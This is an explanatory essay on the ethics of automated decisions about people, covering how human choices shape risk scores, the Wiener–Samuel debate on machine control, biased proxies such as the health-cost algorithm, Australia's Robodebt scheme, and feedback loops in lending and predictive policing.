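# Machine decisions about people: the ethics of delegation and meaningful human control

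## What it means for a machine to decide about a person

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make, or help someone make, decisions about people. Banks use such systems to approve loans, hospitals to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, courts in the United States to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a trial date, and local authorities to choose which homeless households get a home. Some systems act without human review, while others produce a score, ranking or recommendation for a person who formally decides. The ethical dispute is about whether people should delegate such decisions at all and, if they do, how they can keep more than nominal control over the systems. Both questions depend on what a machine does when it "decides" and how much of the decision people have already made by then.

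A housing office might have 100 empty flats and 1,000 applicants. Software scores each applicant using the household's income, its rent arrears and caseworkers' notes. It then ranks the applicants and shows the top 100 to an officer as "recommended". The officer signs each letting, and officially a person has decided all 1,000 cases.

### From record to consequence

A risk score affects a person only when someone acts on it. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps from data to outcome. A model takes recorded facts about a person (X) and returns a predicted risk (R). The organisation turns the risk into a category such as "high risk" (Ŷ), someone makes a decision (D) in light of the category, and the decision affects what happens to the person (Y). People make choices at every step, and the organisation also sets a policy (Z) for the whole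 process, deciding whether to use the tool, for which cases, and with what instructions to staff.

A machine's decision about a person depends first on the form used to describe them. Someone chose the form's fields, and a fact that fits no field is left out. In their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated assessment for state-provided home care that had a field for foot problems. The assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. Similarly, a housing caseworker who types "staying with sister" about a woman who sleeps on her sister's kitchen floor makes her look housed. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) argues that where people's circumstances differ widely, any fixed set of fields will describe many of them badly,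 and that an organisation should then consider human oversight or leaving the decision to humans.

Next, someone has to choose what the model predicts. No database records "need for housing", so developers choose a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for what they want to know. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which the county around Pittsburgh adopted in 2020. Its three models predict whether, within a year, a person will go to jail, enter hospital for a behavioural health problem at public expense, or make four or more publicly funded emergency room visits. The choice of proxy can also favour one group over another. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer that counts lateness against its staff.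 If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that measure puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the rest of the job better.

Organisations must also choose whether to rank people by risk or by how much the decision would help them. Suppose one household has an 80 per cent chance of homelessness without a flat and 70 per cent with one, and another has 50 per cent without and 10 per cent with. Ranking by risk puts the first household ahead, but ranking by benefit puts the second ahead, since a flat cuts its risk by 40 percentage points and the first's by only 10. Raji and colleagues point out that ranking by risk protects the worst-off and is easier to estimate, while ranking by benefit does more good on average when resources are short. They want organisations to debate this choice openly, because an office that adopts an existing tool without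 doing so has made the choice without noticing.

People must then choose how to calculate the score and where "high" begins, because the data determine neither. In Allegheny, each of the three models gives a number from 1 to 20, and the county groups these numbers into bins, adds them up and converts the sum to a final score from 1 to 10. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter". The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let p be the predicted probability of the bad event, a the harm of acting when there was no need, and b the harm of failing to act when there was. Acting does less expected harm when (1 − p) × a is smaller than p × b, that is, when p is greater than a/(a + b). If a missed case of sepsis is nine times as bad as a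 false alarm, the system should page the nurse when the predicted probability exceeds 10 per cent. The usual cut-off of one half makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad, and *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) adds the condition that the prediction model be correctly specified.

Housing authorities have set such cutoffs by hand. In Los Angeles, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), a score of 8 to 17 on a standard vulnerability questionnaire historically gave a person priority for permanent supportive housing. In the invented office, the number of available flats sets the cutoff at rank 100, so whether an applicant makes it depends on everyone else's score as well as her own.

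The last two links are the decision and its effect. Managers decide what the officer may do (accept a name, refuse it, or send it back for more information) and whether the officer must give a written reason for departing from the list. The effect is that the applicant gets a flat or spends another year in temporary accommodation. The office sees only the outcome of the choice it made, so it never learns how applicant 101 would have got on in a flat.

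### Deciding, and having the power to decide

People make so many of the choices behind a machine's output that one may doubt the machine decides anything. The philosopher James Moor addressed this doubt in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), which distinguishes two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, to decide is to select a course of action by any means, as a person does when picking a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, to decide is to investigate the options, weigh them, and select one on that basis.

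Almost everyone would agree that computers decide in the narrow sense, since even a tossed coin can. Moor argues that some computers also decide in the broad sense, and gives the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program. The program looked a few moves ahead and rated each resulting position with a polynomial, a formula whose terms stood for features of the board. It adjusted the weights on those terms by playing many games, until it beat a human champion. A person could choose moves by the same formula, only more slowly, and nobody would deny that the person was deciding.

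Moor thinks a decider need not be conscious of deciding, because people choose food and clothes with little idea why, and steer through heavy traffic while thinking about something else. These examples show that a particular decision can be unconscious, but they fall somewhat short of supporting his claim, because the people in them are conscious at other times and could be asked about the decision afterwards. Still, we don't need to know whether the ranking involved any awareness to work out what happens to the 1,000 applicants.

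A more practical objection is that people decide and merely use computers to do it. Moor replies that this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Power, in his sense, means being in the appropriate situation and having the authority. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. The country uses the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Likewise, a computer can still be the decision-maker when an office uses it to make decisions.

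That answers the objection as stated, though the comparison with a president is limited. A president accepts the office and answers for it, whereas Moor holds that computers are causally but not legally or morally responsible for their decisions. A defender of the objection can therefore reply, correctly, that the officer alone still has the authority to sign a letting. But if the officer signs whatever list comes up, the software has made the selection and the signature only makes it official. Moor's conclusion, "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control", holds for this effective power, regardless of who has formal authority.

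The office still controls the policy, since it can change the weight on arrears or drop the software next year, but it no longer controls individual cases. In one of Moor's examples, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer only found the 20 per cent of employees with the least seniority. The objection is right in this case. Managers chose the size of the cut and the criterion, anyone with a staff list could have worked out the names, and saying that the computer decided hides the managers' decision. The objection gets weaker as people have less control over the criterion, and how much control they have depends on the kind of system.

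### Rules, scores, language models and agents

When a computer applies fixed rules, people do nearly all the weighing. Inside Housing's *City of Edinburgh Council to review 'fairness' of social housing allocation system* describes a housing register that works on points. Applicants who are homeless or threatened with homelessness get more points than those who live with family or have trouble with damp. The stakes are high, since in early 2024 about 24,000 people were waiting and landlords had advertised 2,079 homes in roughly ten months. But a computer that adds up the points does no more than the one in the layoff story. The council and its partners are answerable for the points, and councillors who worried about fairness could order a review of them.

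A statistical score takes at least some of its weights from data. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, combines nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way of estimating a probability from several factors, with the results rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. Most criminal risk tools in use are of this older, simpler kind. Machine learning goes further by fitting many versions of a formula to past cases and keeping the one with the smallest error. Developers can train a program to reproduce human decisions, such as the marks teachers would have given essays, or to predict an outcome, such as whether a loan will be repaid. When the goal is to predict an outcome, *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains, people argue mainly about which outcome to predict, and the data largely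 determine how much each fact counts.

With a language model, a system trained on text that reads and writes text, an office can no longer see how much weight each fact carries. The model can take in the caseworkers' notes whole, but no one has written down how much "kitchen floor" should count. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two language models rank homeless households in St. Louis by comparing their questionnaire answers in pairs, and ran the procedure twice with each model. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the two runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, depending on the model and the group of households. Both models were small and are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how consistent a current model would be. Still, an office that ranks by language model has to check whether it gets the same order twice,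 which is unnecessary with a points table because the same answers always give the same total.

An agent, usually a language model set up to pursue a goal through a series of actions with little supervision, also takes over the investigating. In the housing office, it might write to an applicant for a missing payslip, look up the arrears, revise the score, and send the offer letter. The system would then carry out every part of deciding in Moor's broad sense, and the office would contribute only the goal and the limits.

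### When a recommendation settles the outcome

In decision support, a human formally makes the decision with the system's output available. A decision is solely automated if it has real effects on a person and no human takes a genuine part in it. Most organisations would readily classify the housing office's system as decision support, since an officer signs everything.

Suppose the officer is conscientious. She reads the files of the top 120 applicants, not just the top 100, and turns down 20 of them for good reasons. She decides those 120 cases herself, using the score only as support. The other 880 applicants are refused a flat automatically, without anyone opening their files. If a typing error in the arrears field drops a family from rank 90 to rank 300, the officer won't catch it however careful she is, because she never reads that far down the list.

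In some housing systems, software influences which people staff consider. Newham, the London borough with the most households in temporary accommodation in England, has built a prototype called Domus, with live trials due in July 2026. It uses a language model to pick 20 households for each vacant property and shows a percentage match for each household. Jessel reports in *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations* that the council calls the matches "advisory" because officers review them all, and that the waiting list runs to thousands. It is not clear that this review covers households outside the 20. Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, studied a large US county where caseworkers connect people with housing providers, but a machine-learned risk score effectively determines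 which queue each person joins. People in the lower queues have "effectively no chance".

One can measure whether a score settles the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) defines "algorithmic sensitivity" as the average change in the decision when the decision-maker sees the more favourable of two plausible predictions about the same person instead of the less favourable one. If Y(high) and Y(low) are the decisions under those two predictions, with 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable, the sensitivity is the average of Y(high) − Y(low). An office's choice of software therefore decides an applicant's case if two defensible models rank her 80th and 140th, and she gets a flat under one but not the other.

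Allegheny County comes close to a natural experiment on this, because it replaced one score with another. The old score came from an interview and agreed only weakly with the new one (a correlation of about 0.22). Cheng and colleagues also calculated the new score for earlier clients. Before the switch, enrolment with a housing provider was associated with the old score and, once they adjusted for eligibility and background, had no detectable relation to the new one. After the switch, each extra point on the new ten-point scale was associated with odds of enrolment about a third higher. The pandemic began in the same year and may account for some of the change, but the simplest interpretation is that staff served whoever ranked highest on the current score.

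Staff do not always follow the score. In St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues checked how well the official vulnerability score predicted who received intensive housing help, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.69 for single adults, 0.53 for families and 0.51 for young people, so for the last two groups caseworkers were evidently relying on something else. Judges also often override risk scores, replacing the system's output with their own decision, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Part of the difference is how much discretion staff have. A bail judge has the defendant in the courtroom and wide discretion over release, while in Allegheny strict eligibility rules leave staff little scope to move anyone up or down the waiting list.

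## Do human-entered data make the decision human?

Staff who follow a score closely may still say that people made the decision, because people supplied everything the software had to work with. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People supply the system's data and its instructions.
2. Nothing comes out of the system that people did not put in.
3. Therefore, any decision that comes out is still a human decision.

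Calling the decision human might reassure people that it is accurate because it rests on what people know, that somebody endorses it, or that somebody controls it. One of these can be true without the others. A manager can have full control of a system whose results are wrong, and a result can be accurate even if nobody approved it.

The first premise is true of most of the systems described so far. They run on human-entered data, meaning records that people typed, labelled or reported, although machines now write some of those records too. But these records come from many people who have never met. In the housing office, a clerk enters rent arrears to collect the rent, a caseworker writes notes to remember a visit, and a contractor writes the scoring code, but none of them is choosing who gets a flat. The argument is that their combined contributions amount to a human decision, and this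 depends mostly on the second premise.

### Wiener and Samuel

The second premise is older than electronic computers. *Accepted proofs* (2023) quotes Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". She wrote that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), attacked the premise in a December 1959 lecture, published in *Science* in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) observed that people say nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put into it, and conclude that a machine made by humans must always remain open to human interference and to a change of policy. He thought they should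 give up this whole attitude.

Wiener's evidence came from checkers programs that learned. The best known was written by Arthur Samuel at IBM, and Moor later used it as an example. *Learning to Play* (2026) counts it among the world's first successful self-learning programs. Wiener contrasted such learners with a simpler machine that never changes how it weighs factors such as pieces and mobility. Between games, a learner works out which weights would best have matched the games it won rather than those it lost, then plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours such a machine could beat the person who programmed it. He granted that the list of factors stayed fixed, but because the tactics and weights were new, he concluded that these machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

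Samuel, whose own program seemed to prove Wiener's point, answered him in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. Its apparent intentions, in his view, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified. Samuel held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. Newspapers reported both sides. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces headlines ranging from "Machines That Think Held Evil" to a report that IBM's experts saw no threat.

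Samuel never disputed that his program beat him. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that it did so consistently, and gave Samuel's explanation that the machine's memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel also supported delegating some problems to machines. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote of problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". He kept his position for two decades. In comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) complained that people who shared Wiener's later fears were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

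The two men agreed on nearly all the facts but disagreed over the phrase "put in", which has two meanings. People put something into a system in the first sense if their inputs determine it, and in the second only if they knew of it or meant it. Whoever wrote down the rules of chess put in every possible game in the first sense but hardly any in the second. Samuel's premise is true in the first sense, but the reassuring conclusion requires the second, because people can supply the things that lead to a result without foreseeing or endorsing it. Minsky (1961) recognized both senses in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, writing that a computer does "only what it is told to do" but that people can tell it to search for solutions they do not know themselves.

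Samuel's side of the argument holds up well for today's learned systems in one respect. A credit model's refusal follows from code, training records and a goal that people chose or collected, and no hidden will is needed to explain it. On his view, a bank also cannot excuse itself by treating the refusal as something that merely happened to it. His account is close to complete for systems that apply explicit rules, such as Edinburgh's points-based housing register. The people who write a points table can work out in advance what it will do to a given household. If they have done so and accept the result, we can fairly call it their decision, much as we attribute the outcome to a legislature when a clerk applies its tax table.

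Wiener was right about weights that come from data. Nobody at the bank chose them, and the developers may learn what they are only after training, if they can make sense of them at all. Later programs went well beyond checkers. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human input. After three days it was good enough to beat the version that had played the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to 0. People had supplied the rules and the goal, but the program developed the strategy itself.

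Wiener's word "escape" is too strong. Samuel could no longer foresee or settle each of his program's moves, but he could still switch it off or delete a factor from its list. A housing office is in the same position when it controls its policy but not individual cases. How the machine's speed affects human intervention is a separate question.

Wiener had another argument, which would hold even if machines never did anything original. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it makes far more bottles than anyone will buy. The factory follows the owner's instruction, but "maximum productivity" was only a rough stand-in for what the owner wanted. A decision about a person can go wrong in the same way, and the problem often starts with the records.

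### What recording does to the facts

AlphaGo Zero could do without human examples because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. A housing office has no such rules for deciding who most needs a flat, and it cannot play out a million homeless families' lives to learn from the results. It has to rely on what people wrote down, and writing a fact down changes what a later reader can learn from it.

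Some of what people know never reaches the record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a risk tool's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, and a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant facts that nobody entered, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's manner that reveals little about risk. A system confined to X is worse for lacking U but better for lacking ε. So although gaps in the record don't by themselves show that a person would have decided better, they do mean that the system has less information about the case than the people whose knowledge supposedly went into it.

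Plain mistakes are a different problem, and small error rates add up. Suppose a form has 30 fields and staff fill in each one correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole form is right is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74 per cent, so roughly one form in four contains a mistake. Many of these mistakes will be harmless. A caseworker who reads that a four-year-old earns 40,000 dollars a year will probably query it, but software will use the figure unless someone has written a check for it.

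A form can mislead even if it contains no typing errors. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the target (what a system claims to predict), its proxy, and the label (the recorded classification that the system learns from). Because a label is the product of a procedure, "No diabetes" in a patient's file may mean that a test came back negative or that no doctor ever ordered one.

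Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 diabetics. Doctors have tested 90 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second, without regard to who was ill, and the tests are perfect. The records will show about 90 cases in the first group and 50 in the second. A model trained on these diagnoses will estimate the risk at 9 per cent and 5 per cent, although it is 10 per cent in both groups. Checking the model against similar records would not expose the error, because those records would reflect the same difference in testing.

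In criminal justice, labels depend on the judgements of police, prosecutors and courts. A tool that claims to predict reoffending must predict a recorded event, such as a rearrest or a new conviction. Kusner and Loftus (2020) note that racial bias in policing can affect a count of previous offences, in a comment included in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Plea bargaining can bias the count in the same way, since a defendant may plead guilty because that is more likely to bring a lighter punishment than arguing innocence. Deleting the race field does not remove the problem, because other fields are correlated with race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that these include postcodes in American criminal data, and even age, since Black defendants tend to be younger than White ones.

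All of this is a reason to ask how each field got its value, but not to discard the records, because they are often the only evidence that a group has gone untested or untreated. The best-known study of a bad proxy relied on such records.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools like it score about 200 million people in the United States each year. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the study used the records of 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 were White.

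Most studies of such products are done without access to their internal data. This team had both the scores and the patients' medical data, so it could compare how ill patients with the same score were. Signs of uncontrolled illness showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

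The cause was the choice of what to predict. The software estimated future health care costs, on the reasonable-sounding assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) notes that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. Even accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' need for care, and this finding does not depend on a clerk having mistyped any bills.

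This is hard to fit into Samuel's scheme. If whatever a machine seems to intend is either the programmer's intention or one that follows from it, then the developers had a "subsidiary intention" to rank Black patients below equally sick White ones. Nothing in the study suggests that they meant to. A more natural description is that they intended to find patients in need, picked a measure that was easy to obtain, and did not know what effect it would have.

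Their reaction fits that reading. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the researchers took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. The two sides then built a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, with health measured by the number of active chronic conditions. On one measure, this cut the bias by more than 80 per cent. The episode supports a fairly optimistic view of machine decisions, because people found a fault that affected many patients and largely repaired it by changing one variable. The same preference would have been much harder to find, let alone correct, if it had been spread across thousands of doctors' separate judgements.

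*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* later returned to the cost example with AEquity, a method meant to make such faults easier to catch by comparing how well different outcomes can be learned for different groups. The study compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets, using a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, or about 3 per cent of the available data. AEquity could identify the fairer target even from this small sample. But it can only compare recorded outcomes, so it cannot identify needs that no one recorded.

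### Robodebt

A defender of the reassuring argument can blame statistical learning in the health-cost case, but not in the case of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning. Both premises of the argument were true of Robodebt. Employers entered the wages, officials wrote the rule, and the computer did arithmetic that a clerk could have done by hand.

The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through its Centrelink offices, ran the scheme from a pilot in 2015 until late 2019. It compared the income recipients reported to Centrelink each fortnight with the yearly income their employers reported to the tax office. Before the scheme, officers looked into selected mismatches, often by asking the employer for payroll records. Robodebt shifted that work to the recipient, who got a letter asking for an explanation online. Some of the discrepancies were years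 old, and many people no longer had their payslips. If someone did not answer, or could not prove what they had earned and when, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the period of employment on the tax record, often a full year, and calculated a debt from the result.

The law, however, based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Someone might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and earn nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefit. The tax record would show 26,000 dollars for the year. Dividing that by 26 gives 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person had no income.

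Suppose the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. (The real rates were different but worked similarly.) With no income, the person was entitled to the 600 dollars they received. If the system incorrectly assigns the person an income of 1,000 dollars, the entitlement falls by half of the 800 dollars above the threshold, to 200 dollars. The system then calculates an overpayment of 400 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and generates a debt of 5,200 dollars for someone who owes nothing.

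The same method can also underestimate a debt. If the person had wrongly claimed full benefit during the 13 fortnights of work and none afterwards, the true entitlement would have been zero and the true debt 7,800 dollars, but averaging would still give 5,200. Averaging is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes. Most people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year have incomes that do change, since they usually start or stop claiming because they lost or found a job.

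The yearly total could be correct and still produce the false debt. Adebamowo and colleagues argue that data must represent people truthfully "at the point of use and not merely at the point of collection", and although they write about health research, the distinction also applies to Robodebt. An employer who reported 26,000 dollars for the year had not said how much the person earned in any particular fortnight.

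In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned officials that the legislation might not allow debts calculated this way. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and few other recipients could learn of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish such decisions. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against one recipient, Deanna Amato, was unlawful.

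When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each, and had collected about 751 million from some 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, but the government could not tell which ones by averaging. It dropped the debts, refunded the money and paid 112 million dollars in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further 475 million.

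The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. The commission also found that the scheme, which was forecast to save more than 4 billion dollars, had a net cost of about 565 million. Its 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated decisions in government, with plain-language explanations for the public and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms.

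### Accuracy, endorsement and control

Robodebt shows that the premises of the reassuring argument can be true and the decision still false, so the human origin of the data does not establish that the decision is accurate. That origin does provide a way to check the decision. An employer had paid the wages, so there had once been payslips, and a call to the payroll office would often have settled the matter. Similarly, the hospital's records of chronic illness made it possible to test the cost score. In both cases, someone found the error by comparing the output with the fact it was supposed to represent.

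Endorsement is harder to determine, because people can endorse a rule, a result, or both. The makers of the health software chose to predict cost, then helped change the target when they saw the results. It would be odd to say they had endorsed the earlier rankings. Robodebt's officials are harder to excuse, since some of them knew of the objections to averaging and continued with it. One can reasonably say they endorsed the method, but they had not looked at the individual debts, and the law did not permit the method even with their support. Endorsement in a strong sense would require that someone with the authority to decide has seen what the rule does in cases like this one and accepts it. Supplying a wage figure falls far short of that. How much blame the people who approved the method deserve is a separate question.

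The argument is strongest on control. People who choose the fields, labels and formula can change them, as the repair of the health score shows. But this power mostly affects later cases, and it depends on information reaching the people who hold it. Wiener compared the lack of such information to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles may be unable to stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. Robodebt's managers could withdraw any debt on any day, but that could help the person with 13 empty fortnights only if an official opened the file and asked when the money had been earned.

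## Systems that process their own outputs

The wage figures in Robodebt and the medical bills behind the health-cost score came from outside those systems. In many systems, the outputs also change the data that the system later learns from or reads. This is called a feedback loop. When the housing office retrains its software on tenants' records, for example, the old ranking has already determined whose records exist.

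Machine outputs get back into the data in four ways: decisions determine which outcomes anyone can record, predictions change what people do, models train on text that other models wrote, and a model assessing someone may read another model's account of them. Even when people type or sign the records, the machine influences which records exist, what happened to the people in them, or how the account reads. The argument from human origin leaves out this influence.

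In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops into five kinds by what the decision changes. Lending can involve all five at once.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
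| Individual | The person's real circumstances | A loan makes a borrower better or worse able to repay |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A credit score rises after repayment |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Only approved borrowers have repayment records |
| Outcome | The result the model tries to predict | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

Some people respond to a system strategically, for instance by opening several credit lines to raise their credit score. Pagan and colleagues call the resulting feedback loops adversarial. They apply the term even when a student studies harder to meet a published admission rule, although the college presumably wants that response.

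A loop can also correct errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In one version, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As it observed what those users clicked on, the error shrank to about zero. In another version, users who got no recommendation left, so the platform could no longer observe them and correct its mistakes about them. Newcomers tended to resemble the users who remained, and the less interested group fell from 504 members to 89.

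### Outcomes that no one observes

A bank that refuses a borrower never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls data like the bank's "selectively labeled" because earlier decisions determined whose outcomes anyone observed. Medicine has an older name, verification bias, for a closely related problem that arises when only some patients get the definitive test. Researchers have studied it since 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

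Missing outcomes can far outnumber recorded ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 applications to LendingClub, an American online lender. The data contain 337,277 refusals and 53,367 loans with a known result, of which 8,644 ended in default. The default rate among these borrowers was 16 per cent. Among all applicants, it could have been anything from 2 per cent, if everyone refused would have repaid, to 89 per cent, if none of them would. Nobody believes either extreme, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people the lender refused. The two groups are also recorded differently, because the credit department may have reduced the loan amount listed for a borrower, while the amount listed for a refused applicant is the sum requested.

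*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit model is for everyone who applies. A bank that tests a new model on its own borrowers will not notice this problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

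Retraining can make matters worse even if nobody's behaviour changes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with an extreme example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. It can be pictured as a town where 90 per cent of loan applicants live north of the river, 10 per cent live south of it, and all of them would repay. The bank's model has one adjustable number, θ, which cannot be negative. It gives southerners a score of θ and northerners a score of −θ, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least zero.

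If the bank could train the model on everyone, the best θ would be 0, and the bank would lend to the whole town. But if it starts with any θ above 0, it lends only to southerners. They all repay, so the θ that best fits the bank's records is the largest the model allows. Every record is accurate, and a person may have entered each one. Yet fitting the model to these records lowers the northerners' scores further, even though they would have repaid too.

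### Patrols that find what they look for

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the same problem in software that uses past incidents to decide where to send police. The model has one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. A red ball stands for a recorded incident in district A and a black ball for one in district B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district. The officer looks for crime only there that day, and if the officer finds one, the urn gains a ball of that colour.

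In a simple example, districts A and B have equal crime, the urn starts with one red ball for A and one black ball for B, and the officer finds something every day. On day one, each district has a 50 per cent chance of a patrol. If the officer goes to A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so A's chance on day two is 67 per cent. If the officer goes to A again, its chance on day three is 75 per cent. The probability that the first three patrols all go to A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, compared with one in eight if a fair coin decided each patrol.

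The share of red balls eventually settles at an arbitrary level. From this starting point, every share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of two identical districts ends up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols. If the officer finds crimes less often, the process takes longer but has the same range of results.

When the districts differ slightly, the result is no longer arbitrary, but it is still wrong. If the officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11 per cent chance in B, then B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 per cent, because the aim in this model is to patrol in proportion to crime. While the urn is evenly split, B supplies 52.4 per cent of the new balls. But once B has 52.4 per cent of the balls in the urn, the officer visits it more often, and it supplies 54.8 per cent of the new ones.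 B's share of the new balls stays above its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps rising towards 100 per cent, and in the long run the officer goes only to B.

Including crimes that residents report themselves helps, because these reports do not depend on patrols. If reported incidents and those found by patrols have equal weight, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives B 53.6 per cent of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4. The error is larger when the districts differ more. With crime rates of 10 and 20 per cent, B gets 73 per cent of the patrols when it should get 67.

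Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding records from a district in proportion to how often police go there. In the urn version, someone draws a second ball after each discovery and adds a ball for that discovery only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. Suppose district A gets 90 per cent of the patrols and district B gets the rest. In 1,000 days the officer finds 90 crimes on 900 visits to A and 11 on 100 visits to B. Dropping 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's leaves 9 and 9.9, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11 between the districts' crime rates.

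They also simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. Of two districts, the one with the higher rate should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. The uncorrected urn model sent every patrol there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. Filtering the records also brought PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities were using, close to the right rates, though its forecasts remained noisy.

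This is good evidence that the loop can occur, but it does not show how strong the loop has been in any real city. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they overlook drug use in one district and record it in another, discarding records by patrol share won't remove that difference, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might then fail.

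### Predictions that change the outcome

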